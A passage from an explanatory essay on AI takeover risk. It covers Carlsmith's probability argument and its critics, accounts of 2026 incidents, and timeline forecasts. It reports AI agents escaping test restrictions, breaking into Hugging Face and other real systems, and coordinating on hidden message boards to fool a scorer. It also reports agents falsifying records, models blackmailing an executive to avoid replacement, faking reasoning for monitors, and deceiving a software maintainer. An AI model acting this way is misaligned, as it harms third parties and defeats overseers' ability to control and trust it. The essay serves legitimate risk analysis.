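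Even near-absolute power need not reduce anyone else's power. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are each so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, which brings the argument back to whether people and AI systems would want different things.

### Carlsmith's six premises

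In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) tries to state the whole argument and assign probabilities to its premises. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably accurately what gaining or losing power over people would lead to. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

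| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in such ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
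| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and calls the numbers unstable. The low figure for premise 3 reflects several hopes: that training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might help a lot, that ordinary tests should expose many problems, and that a system would fool its testers only if it had a fairly particular set of incentives. On premise 5, Carlsmith notes that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is terrible but very far from the end of human power.

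Most of the philosophical dispute concerns premises 3 and 5. The next table shows how the final figure changes when the probabilities of those two vary and the other four stay at Carlsmith's estimates.

| | Premise 5 at 10% | Premise 5 at 40% | Premise 5 at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 3 at 10% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Premise 3 at 40% | 1.3% | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| Premise 3 at 80% | 2.6% | 10.3% | 20.6% |

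Two people who agree about everything else can thus differ by a factor of 64. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses for all the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. Companies now deploy agents that plan and carry out a day's work, so his estimates of 65% and 80% for the first two premises look low. Setting both to 100% would by itself raise the total to 9.9%.

Carlsmith raised the estimate to above 10% in a note of May 2022. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), written on joining a leading AI company, gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology will destroy humanity's entire future. This figure has no 2070 deadline, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Carlsmith adds that no developer, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for the safety of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field.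 Carlsmith thinks the best available plan is to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem.

Some critics think that multiplying the premises' probabilities makes the final estimate too low. People rarely assign a premise more than about 90%, and ten premises at 90% multiply to only 35%. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate the later ones. For instance, if AI systems had already caused $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, that would be a strong sign that the world was bad at stopping them, so the probability of premise 5 should rise. And the disaster could happen even if one of the premises were false. In the online discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Bensinger objected that a 5% estimate means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident.

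Carlsmith accepts that the estimate is a lower bound because some routes to takeover don't fit the premises, and would add a percentage point or two for them. But Carlsmith replied that not splitting a claim into premises can hide how many things it requires. The report also includes a version with three premises, given probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. This agreement is weak reassurance, because Carlsmith had already settled on the longer version and wanted the two to match.

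The same arithmetic can make disaster look likely. Suppose safety requires that researchers solve alignment, that every leading developer uses the solution, and that governments stop anyone who won't. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are met, the chance of safety is 51%. The answer depends a good deal on which outcome is broken into steps, so the separate premises are more informative than the product.

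### The stronger claim of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are far more confident. They summarise the argument of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) in an online supplement, *Are you just pessimistic?* They argue that researchers are trying to build AI far more intelligent than any human and will probably succeed, but that current methods give people very little ability to choose where such AI would steer the future. Most possible directions would be bad, they say, because people are almost never the most efficient means to an end.

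Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that hopeful and gloomy stories should cancel out to a middling probability. They imagine someone predicting that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. Anybody could write hundreds of stories in which this happens, but the prediction would still be absurd because something so specific won't happen unless something powerful works to bring it about. They think a future in which superintelligence treats people well is specific in the same way.

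They also think the usual way of making technology safe would fail. Engineers learn from crashes and explosions, but a superintelligence that escaped control would leave nobody in a position to try again. Lessons from weaker systems might not help either, because those systems could not have taken control, whatever their goals were.

The comparison with whales is weaker than it looks, because developers are trying to produce AI that treats people well, while nobody is trying to produce eight purple whales. Thorstad's objection to counting reward functions also applies here, since a large number of bad possibilities matters only if the process that selects among them is close to blind. The case therefore depends on the premise about training. The agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support for that premise.

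Thorstad answers that such failures mostly come from very simple systems. A program trained only on keys and chests may well learn to hoard keys, but a language model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge understands why that would be a mistake. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and said that this would cause unnecessary harm.

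The exchange is good evidence that a model can understand what people mean by a badly worded goal. It is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do with real power, because nothing is at stake for the model when it answers a hypothetical question, and a system can understand a value without acting on it. But the training that teaches a model to interpret requests sensibly also affects how it carries them out, so the exchange is still some evidence about behavior. Tarsney, who partly defends instrumental convergence, thinks it is unclear whether alignment will be hard.

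Carlsmith replies more cautiously that a system may not need perfect goals, as long as it refrains from harmful power-seeking in the situations it will actually meet. People can influence those situations by limiting its abilities, monitoring it and controlling its access. The wholesaler, for example, could have kept the activity log on a separate server. But a superintelligence might get itself into situations that nobody planned for.

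### Could people correct the errors along the way?

The claim that there will be no second try assumes a fairly sharp break between systems too weak to be dangerous and systems too strong to stop. Carlsmith thinks a series of worsening failures is also plausible, with AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure before people contain them. Each failure could lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements. Societies have shown this kind of restraint before. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large cut in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the US, and societies have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

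Carlsmith also describes how correction could fail. Capabilities might grow too fast for institutions to respond, especially if AI does the research. Safer methods might cost more, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. A misaligned system might also behave well for years after its release, giving people no failures to learn from, until open defiance became worth the risk.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) tests a popular version of the hopeful view, which it calls the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker puts it most briefly, saying that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Others say that AI will depend on people for power and chips until the whole economy is automated, that nobody has to give it weapons, or that somebody can always turn it off.

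Swoboda and colleagues put little trust in checkpoints that come after superintelligence exists. They argue that such a system could earn money on the markets, hack into weapons facilities, and copy itself widely before anyone tried to shut it down. They infer much of this from the definition of superintelligence, which guarantees only that the system is much better than people, not that it can do anything it likes. Carlsmith points out that some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and slow physical experiments, which would delay even a very intelligent system. It would still be unwise to rely on outwitting a system that is by definition far better at planning than we are.

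They find it more promising to stop before anyone builds a superintelligence. People would have to recognise the danger in time, although new abilities can appear unexpectedly and developers understand little about how their models work inside. They would also have to cooperate. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. One refused request doesn't show that governments could never enforce a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves believe that humanity can stop AI development, and that with much more time it might learn to build superintelligence safely.

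### Human frailty and distraction

Swoboda and colleagues also examine the argument that the real danger is human frailty, such as recklessness, greed and belief in hype, so there is little need to study AI takeover. They agree that better human conduct would prevent many disasters. But if every bad decision counts as frailty, then every technological accident results from it, and the advice to reduce frailty is empty. To make the advice specific, someone would have to work out which human mistakes could lead to a takeover, and that requires studying takeover scenarios.

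Probably the best-known objection is that talk of existential risk distracts from the biased outputs, misinformation and loss of privacy that AI already causes, to the benefit of the companies responsible. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make this argument. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for it. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias and fraud, and searches for AI ethics held steady or grew as worries about extinction spread. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are likely, for instance over which kinds of rules to write first.

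Their evidence comes mainly from the US in 2023 and 2024, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious stake in the answer. A more basic problem is that the objection concerns where attention should go. Even if it were entirely correct, it would be a reason to talk about takeover less, but it wouldn't make any of Carlsmith's premises less likely.

### The premises in dispute

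Few people in this debate deny that power is useful for many goals. They disagree most about what training does to a system's values. Thorstad expects a capable system to learn enough about morality, even from flawed training, to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares think training leaves a system's goals largely to chance. Carlsmith originally gave closer to even odds that alignment would prove much harder than building a system that only looks safe.

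A second disagreement is about how much power an AI could gain. If one system could gain near-absolute power, even a modest flaw in its goals might make the attempt worthwhile. If it were instead one of many systems and institutions of similar strength, the same flaw would more often lead to theft, fraud or sabotage that others could resist.

The remaining dispute is whether dangerous systems will fail visibly while people can still stop them, and whether people will then act. Logic cannot settle this or determine how well training works. Much therefore depends on how AI systems behave when their instructions, their rewards and their overseers' wishes conflict.

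## What have AI systems already done against their makers' intentions?

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems in laboratories showed early signs of some of the abilities needed for a loss of control, but not at levels that could enable one. They also called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous" (quoted in Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Associated Press). Until the summer of 2026, most of the evidence about misaligned agents came from staged experiments. In July and August, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into the computers of organisations that nobody had asked them to attack.

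### A staged threat of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the best-known of the experiments, tested 16 models from several developers in a simulation where they handled email at an invented company called Summit Bridge. In the main scenario, the model's instructions were to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that the company was changing direction, that an executive named Kyle would replace the model that afternoon with one that had different goals, and that Kyle was having an affair.

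In 96% of runs, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the replacement. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The blackmail nearly disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. Telling the models not to use personal affairs as leverage greatly reduced the blackmail but did not stop it.

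Critics had good reason to call the setting contrived. The inbox contained little except a threat and a way to avert it, and the researchers had deliberately left few gentler options. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. A model might also treat such a neat plot as fiction and play the expected part, but one result counts against that explanation. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the runs where its written reasoning treated the situation as real, but in under 7% of those where it treated it as a test.

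Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards never resort to blackmail in this test. But the test is now famous, and Bengio and colleagues found that models were more often able to tell tests from real use, so the newer models may be recognising it. The study is good evidence that a model given a goal, a threat and a secret can resort to blackmail without anyone suggesting it, but we can learn very little from it about how often that would happen in an ordinary office.

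### METR's findings in the spring

METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, put little weight on synthetic demonstrations of this kind in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It asked whether these models, acting as agents, could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

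According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The agents could finish some software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that began with this research, lists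 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception.

A METR researcher also spent some weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The researcher had the advantage of planning in private, whereas today's models do their hardest thinking in written text, called a chain of thought, that the company can read. METR concluded that monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

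### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test.

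The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
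| 4–8 July | Agents' activity crashes an internal service; staff rebuild it, which wipes the message board; the tests resume and the agents set up another |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data are safe |
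| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and says so publicly |

About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

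Within four hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They therefore already had the answers to the test when they attacked Hugging Face, although early coverage, including a report by Fortune (2026), said they were looking for them. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an automatic scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so days of hacking did not raise their scores.

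The agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Some accepted a serious risk of failing their own task in order to gather information for the others. Around 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done, although every falsification it found was a small and obvious trial. The agents aimed to deceive the scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

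They also often recognised that they were doing something wrong. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused, but it carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A few agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left. Of 533 agents that were on the board well before the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

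Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Its staff rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. They had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so the staff used a model that ran on their own computers. By 19 July the agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

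The alert at OpenAI came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face, which had already found the intrusion itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The team that noticed the messages in May did not get their significance across to the people who handled the July crash. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. After the breach, OpenAI locked away the research model, paused some training, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

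The outside investigators, two METR researchers and Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, where they had about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board. They concentrated on 7–13 July, so they did not study the earlier misbehaviour in training or the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. They could not question the research model. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

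The text was too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. METR found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The counts of agents and messages are probably about right, but the descriptions of motive call for more caution.

### Other break-ins

The news from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. The earliest break-in was in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

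These cases differ from the OpenAI one in an important way. The models' instructions told them to attack a fictional target and said that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor, they did have it. Three models then reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and continued anyway. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
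- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Its reasoning noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then talked itself out of the worry, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the setting was staged.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

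Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for most of the activity, since a model has some excuse for believing that everything is a simulation if it has been told so. That excuse does not apply to Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing that it was not in a simulation.

Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. In the same week, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published an account of 17 unsanctioned actions during its own tests, 15 of them by a Claude Mythos 5 agent. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes the most serious one. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to pressure the person who maintained it. A human maintainer recognized the deception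 and refused the code. The testers had allowed internet access, but nobody had prompted the agent to deceive anyone.

In June an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The government learned of this only in September. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable, and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text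 messages that revealed further delays and some worry within the government.

OpenAI has begun to publish such cases regularly. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first batch under the company's new disclosure rules, including an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". By mid-October the list had reached 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest four as critical, yet took months to discover or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The list cannot be used to estimate how common such behaviour is, because it leaves out the far larger number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

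### How serious were they?

All of these incidents are Deviations, the mildest degree on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. Even if the Hugging Face attack had cost $100 million, far more than the known damage suggests, it would score only 54, and Bounded Loss of Control starts at about 62. The attack was also not a loss of control under the safety report's definition, because OpenAI could end the activity by stopping the tests. But it was one under the literal wording of the EU Code, because OpenAI plainly could not reliably direct its models.

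A scale based on cost misses the fact that hundreds of agents pursued a project of their own for more than a week without the knowledge of anyone who had the authority to stop them. IST uses a different scale, from Level 0 for normal operation to Level 5 for a fundamental compromise of control. It puts the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK incidents at Level 2, because the agents' behaviour had spread from test environments to real systems and because several warning signs indicated the same problem.

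The July attack also fits METR's conclusions from May fairly well. The agents organised themselves on a scale that few people had expected, but nobody was looking for them at the time, and OpenAI could shut them down once it looked.

### Persistence, odd conditions or a warning?

The mildest reading is that the agents were only trying too hard to complete their tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board. Many were probably impossible. Anthropic likewise saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. A reader commenting on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), an essay by Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, noted that hiding information and influencing the evaluator can become useful to a system focused on finishing its task.

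Persistence at a task is a well-supported explanation, but not a very reassuring one. The argument from instrumental convergence requires only that power be useful for a machine's goals, not that the machine want power for its own sake. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect credentials and access because these might help the group. In Thorstad's terms, this is Goal Pursuit in practice, though still very far from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Persistence also doesn't explain why some agents risked their own task to help others. OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in which agents legitimately worked in teams.

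Others put more weight on the conditions of the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had both switched off safeguards used in their public products so that they could measure what the models could do. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary customer's agent will do.

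They are a better guide to what happens inside AI companies, which routinely run their newest models with fewer safeguards because they don't yet know what those models can do. The agents at OpenAI had also begun passing messages during training, well before the July tests. A hundredfold reduction is less comforting when agents work together. As a crude estimate, it would cut the 700 attackers to about seven, and in July discoveries by one or two agents were enough to draw in hundreds.

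OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot". Cotra says it feels more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover, though this is an impression, since nobody can measure the distance. The earlier cheating typically involved a single agent editing the tests it had to pass, while in July more than a thousand agents worked on shared projects that outlasted any one of them. Some of the apparent rise in incidents must come from companies searching their records more carefully after July.

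The case for treating the incidents as a warning depends more on how long people took to notice them than on the agents' goals, which were modest and rather silly. Hugging Face caught its intruders within days, but Anthropic's earliest break-in went undiscovered for about three months, and the Australian government heard about the Medicare breach three months late. None of these agents seems to have tried hard to hide from people. Cotra fears that later agents will, in which case there may not be another warning this clear.

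## How likely is a loss of control, and how soon could it come?

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast episode from late November, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control and misaligned systems will be "running the show" in a couple of years. Whether those systems would then kill anyone is a separate question, and Kokotajlo objected when the host introduced him as someone who believes that AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years.

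Such mix-ups are easy to make, because a forecast of disaster combines answers to three questions: when AI will be capable enough to escape control, whether people would then lose control of it, and how bad that would be. Suppose one person puts the chance that AI will be capable enough by 2030 at 60%, and another puts it at 20%. If both think people would then have a 10% chance of losing control, they should put the chance of a loss by 2030 at 6% and 2%. A third person who agrees with the first about timing, but puts the chance of losing control at only 1%, arrives at 0.6%. Somebody who expects very powerful AI soon can therefore be less worried than somebody who expects it much later.

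### When could AI be capable enough?

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use a milestone they call the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches it roughly when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. On 10 November, all of them forecast that this would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the milestone soonest, had given it only even odds of happening before 2029.

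The main reason for the change was METR's investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. In Kokotajlo's model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%.

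A doubling may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it implies a far larger boost to the researchers themselves. Capabilities grow through more computing power and through better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments, which Cotra represents with a simple model:

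speed of discovery ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays the same, doubling the speed of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the boost at about twelve. If better AI then speeds up the work on its successor, progress could accelerate very quickly.

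Outsiders can check little of this. METR redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, along with its reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI, and Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the full version. The square root is also an assumption. If experiments matter more than labour, extra AI researchers will soon have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind and the other guest on the podcast, has a similar doubt. Kokotajlo expects a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips, and each improvement speeds up the search for the next. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this in the next three years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

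The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives even later dates. Its panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. In April and May 2026, panel members forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. To qualify, a commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

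| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company prefers AI researchers alone to the best human ones without AI | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil, speaking to Patel | Runaway improvement from software alone | 10–20% within three years |
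| Erdil, speaking to Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agree that general intelligence exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that the milestone arrives this century. Multiplying by their median probability that it does lowers the chance of arrival by 2050 from 50% to about 40%, and the chance by 2039 from 25% to about 20%. Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance to a harder milestone more than a decade earlier, so the difference in milestones can't explain the whole gap between the forecasts.

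The panel has underestimated the pace of AI progress on some nearer-term questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. AI has already done so. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to present a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. In spring 2026 the panel also forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Every group's median was between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at three hours and six minutes.

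These misses justify moving the panel's dates earlier, but they were in mathematics and software, where AI learns quickly because a computer can check the answers. Many jobs in the panel's definition involve work that can't be checked that way. The panel also answered before the events of the summer and METR's findings at Anthropic.

The forecasts with short timelines are less independent than they look. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI within 6–12 months. Both statements came within weeks of METR's report, which Patel cites, as do Lifland and colleagues. If METR is wrong about Anthropic, several forecasters will have made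 the same mistake.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. There is now strong evidence that AI is taking over a growing share of AI research. But the claim that this will produce superintelligence next year relies on extrapolating from about a year of data at one company.

### Could a swarm of agents take over the internet?

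In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave an earlier date for a narrower event. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he worried that in 6–12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. At $300 billion, the event would score about 78 on Stix and colleagues' scale, making it a Bounded Loss of Control.

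Amodei starts from the July attack on Hugging Face, which did little economic damage, and imagines an AI swarm that is just as misaligned but much more capable. Such a swarm might not be far off, because AI has been improving drastically faster since about the summer. Amodei attributes this to AI increasingly helping to build its successors. Milder incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, suggest that the problem is not confined to OpenAI. Amodei gives no probability, but warns about what a swarm could do if safeguards don't improve, and therefore argues for slowing development until they do.

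In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) found security specialists divided. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said the internet's many different networks and technologies would make a complete takeover nearly impossible and very expensive, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute said that an ordinary botnet costs little to run, whereas a swarm needs AI models and computing power. A model's supplier can watch the swarm and cut it off, and attackers who use an open model still have to pay for computing. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that nobody had shown the steps from concept to reality.

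Others thought the danger was real even if the wording was imprecise. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that persistent swarms could do many billions of dollars of damage today and would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect.

Dhamani has a good objection to the literal claim about the entire internet, but Madduluri's route doesn't require all of it. Lee is right that computing power is a constraint, but in July the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers, and the company still took eight days after the break-in to start stopping them. A few agents could also direct conventional malware, which needs no AI model on each hijacked machine. Notch's complaint is harder to answer, because Amodei does not say how a swarm would spread that far, or why it would take 6–12 months rather than three years.

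### More than halfway to a takeover?

Cotra's remark about the July attack describes a distance to takeover, though it is easy to misread as a probability. In a clarification added on 30 August to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra explains that the remark refers to a takeover that starts inside an AI company. The distance is measured by what the agents were inclined to do: how many took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how much they deceived.

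Cotra thinks another jump of the same size could motivate agents to maintain a hidden group inside a company. She thinks leading agents will probably be able to establish one within six months, by about the end of February 2027. Such a group might then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could come to control the development of later AI. If governments and armies depended on that AI by then, the group might be able to seize power over them too.

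Cotra's forecast gives a date only for the hidden group. For a takeover to follow, the company would have to keep missing the group while supplying it with better models and more computing power, and states would have to become dependent. Any of these steps could fail to happen, and several would take time. The forecast is therefore compatible with a fairly low chance of takeover in 2027, although a company that doesn't find the group early would be much less likely to find it later.

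People inside the companies have evidence that outsiders lack. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. They said these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for human monitors. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want to stop training new models.

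OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The report is good evidence of serious worry among people who work with the models. But it can't show what share of the staff agree, because it isn't a survey and people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a journalist. Even a model that is hard to contain in a test may be far from able to survive outside the company.

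### What do surveys say about the likelihood?

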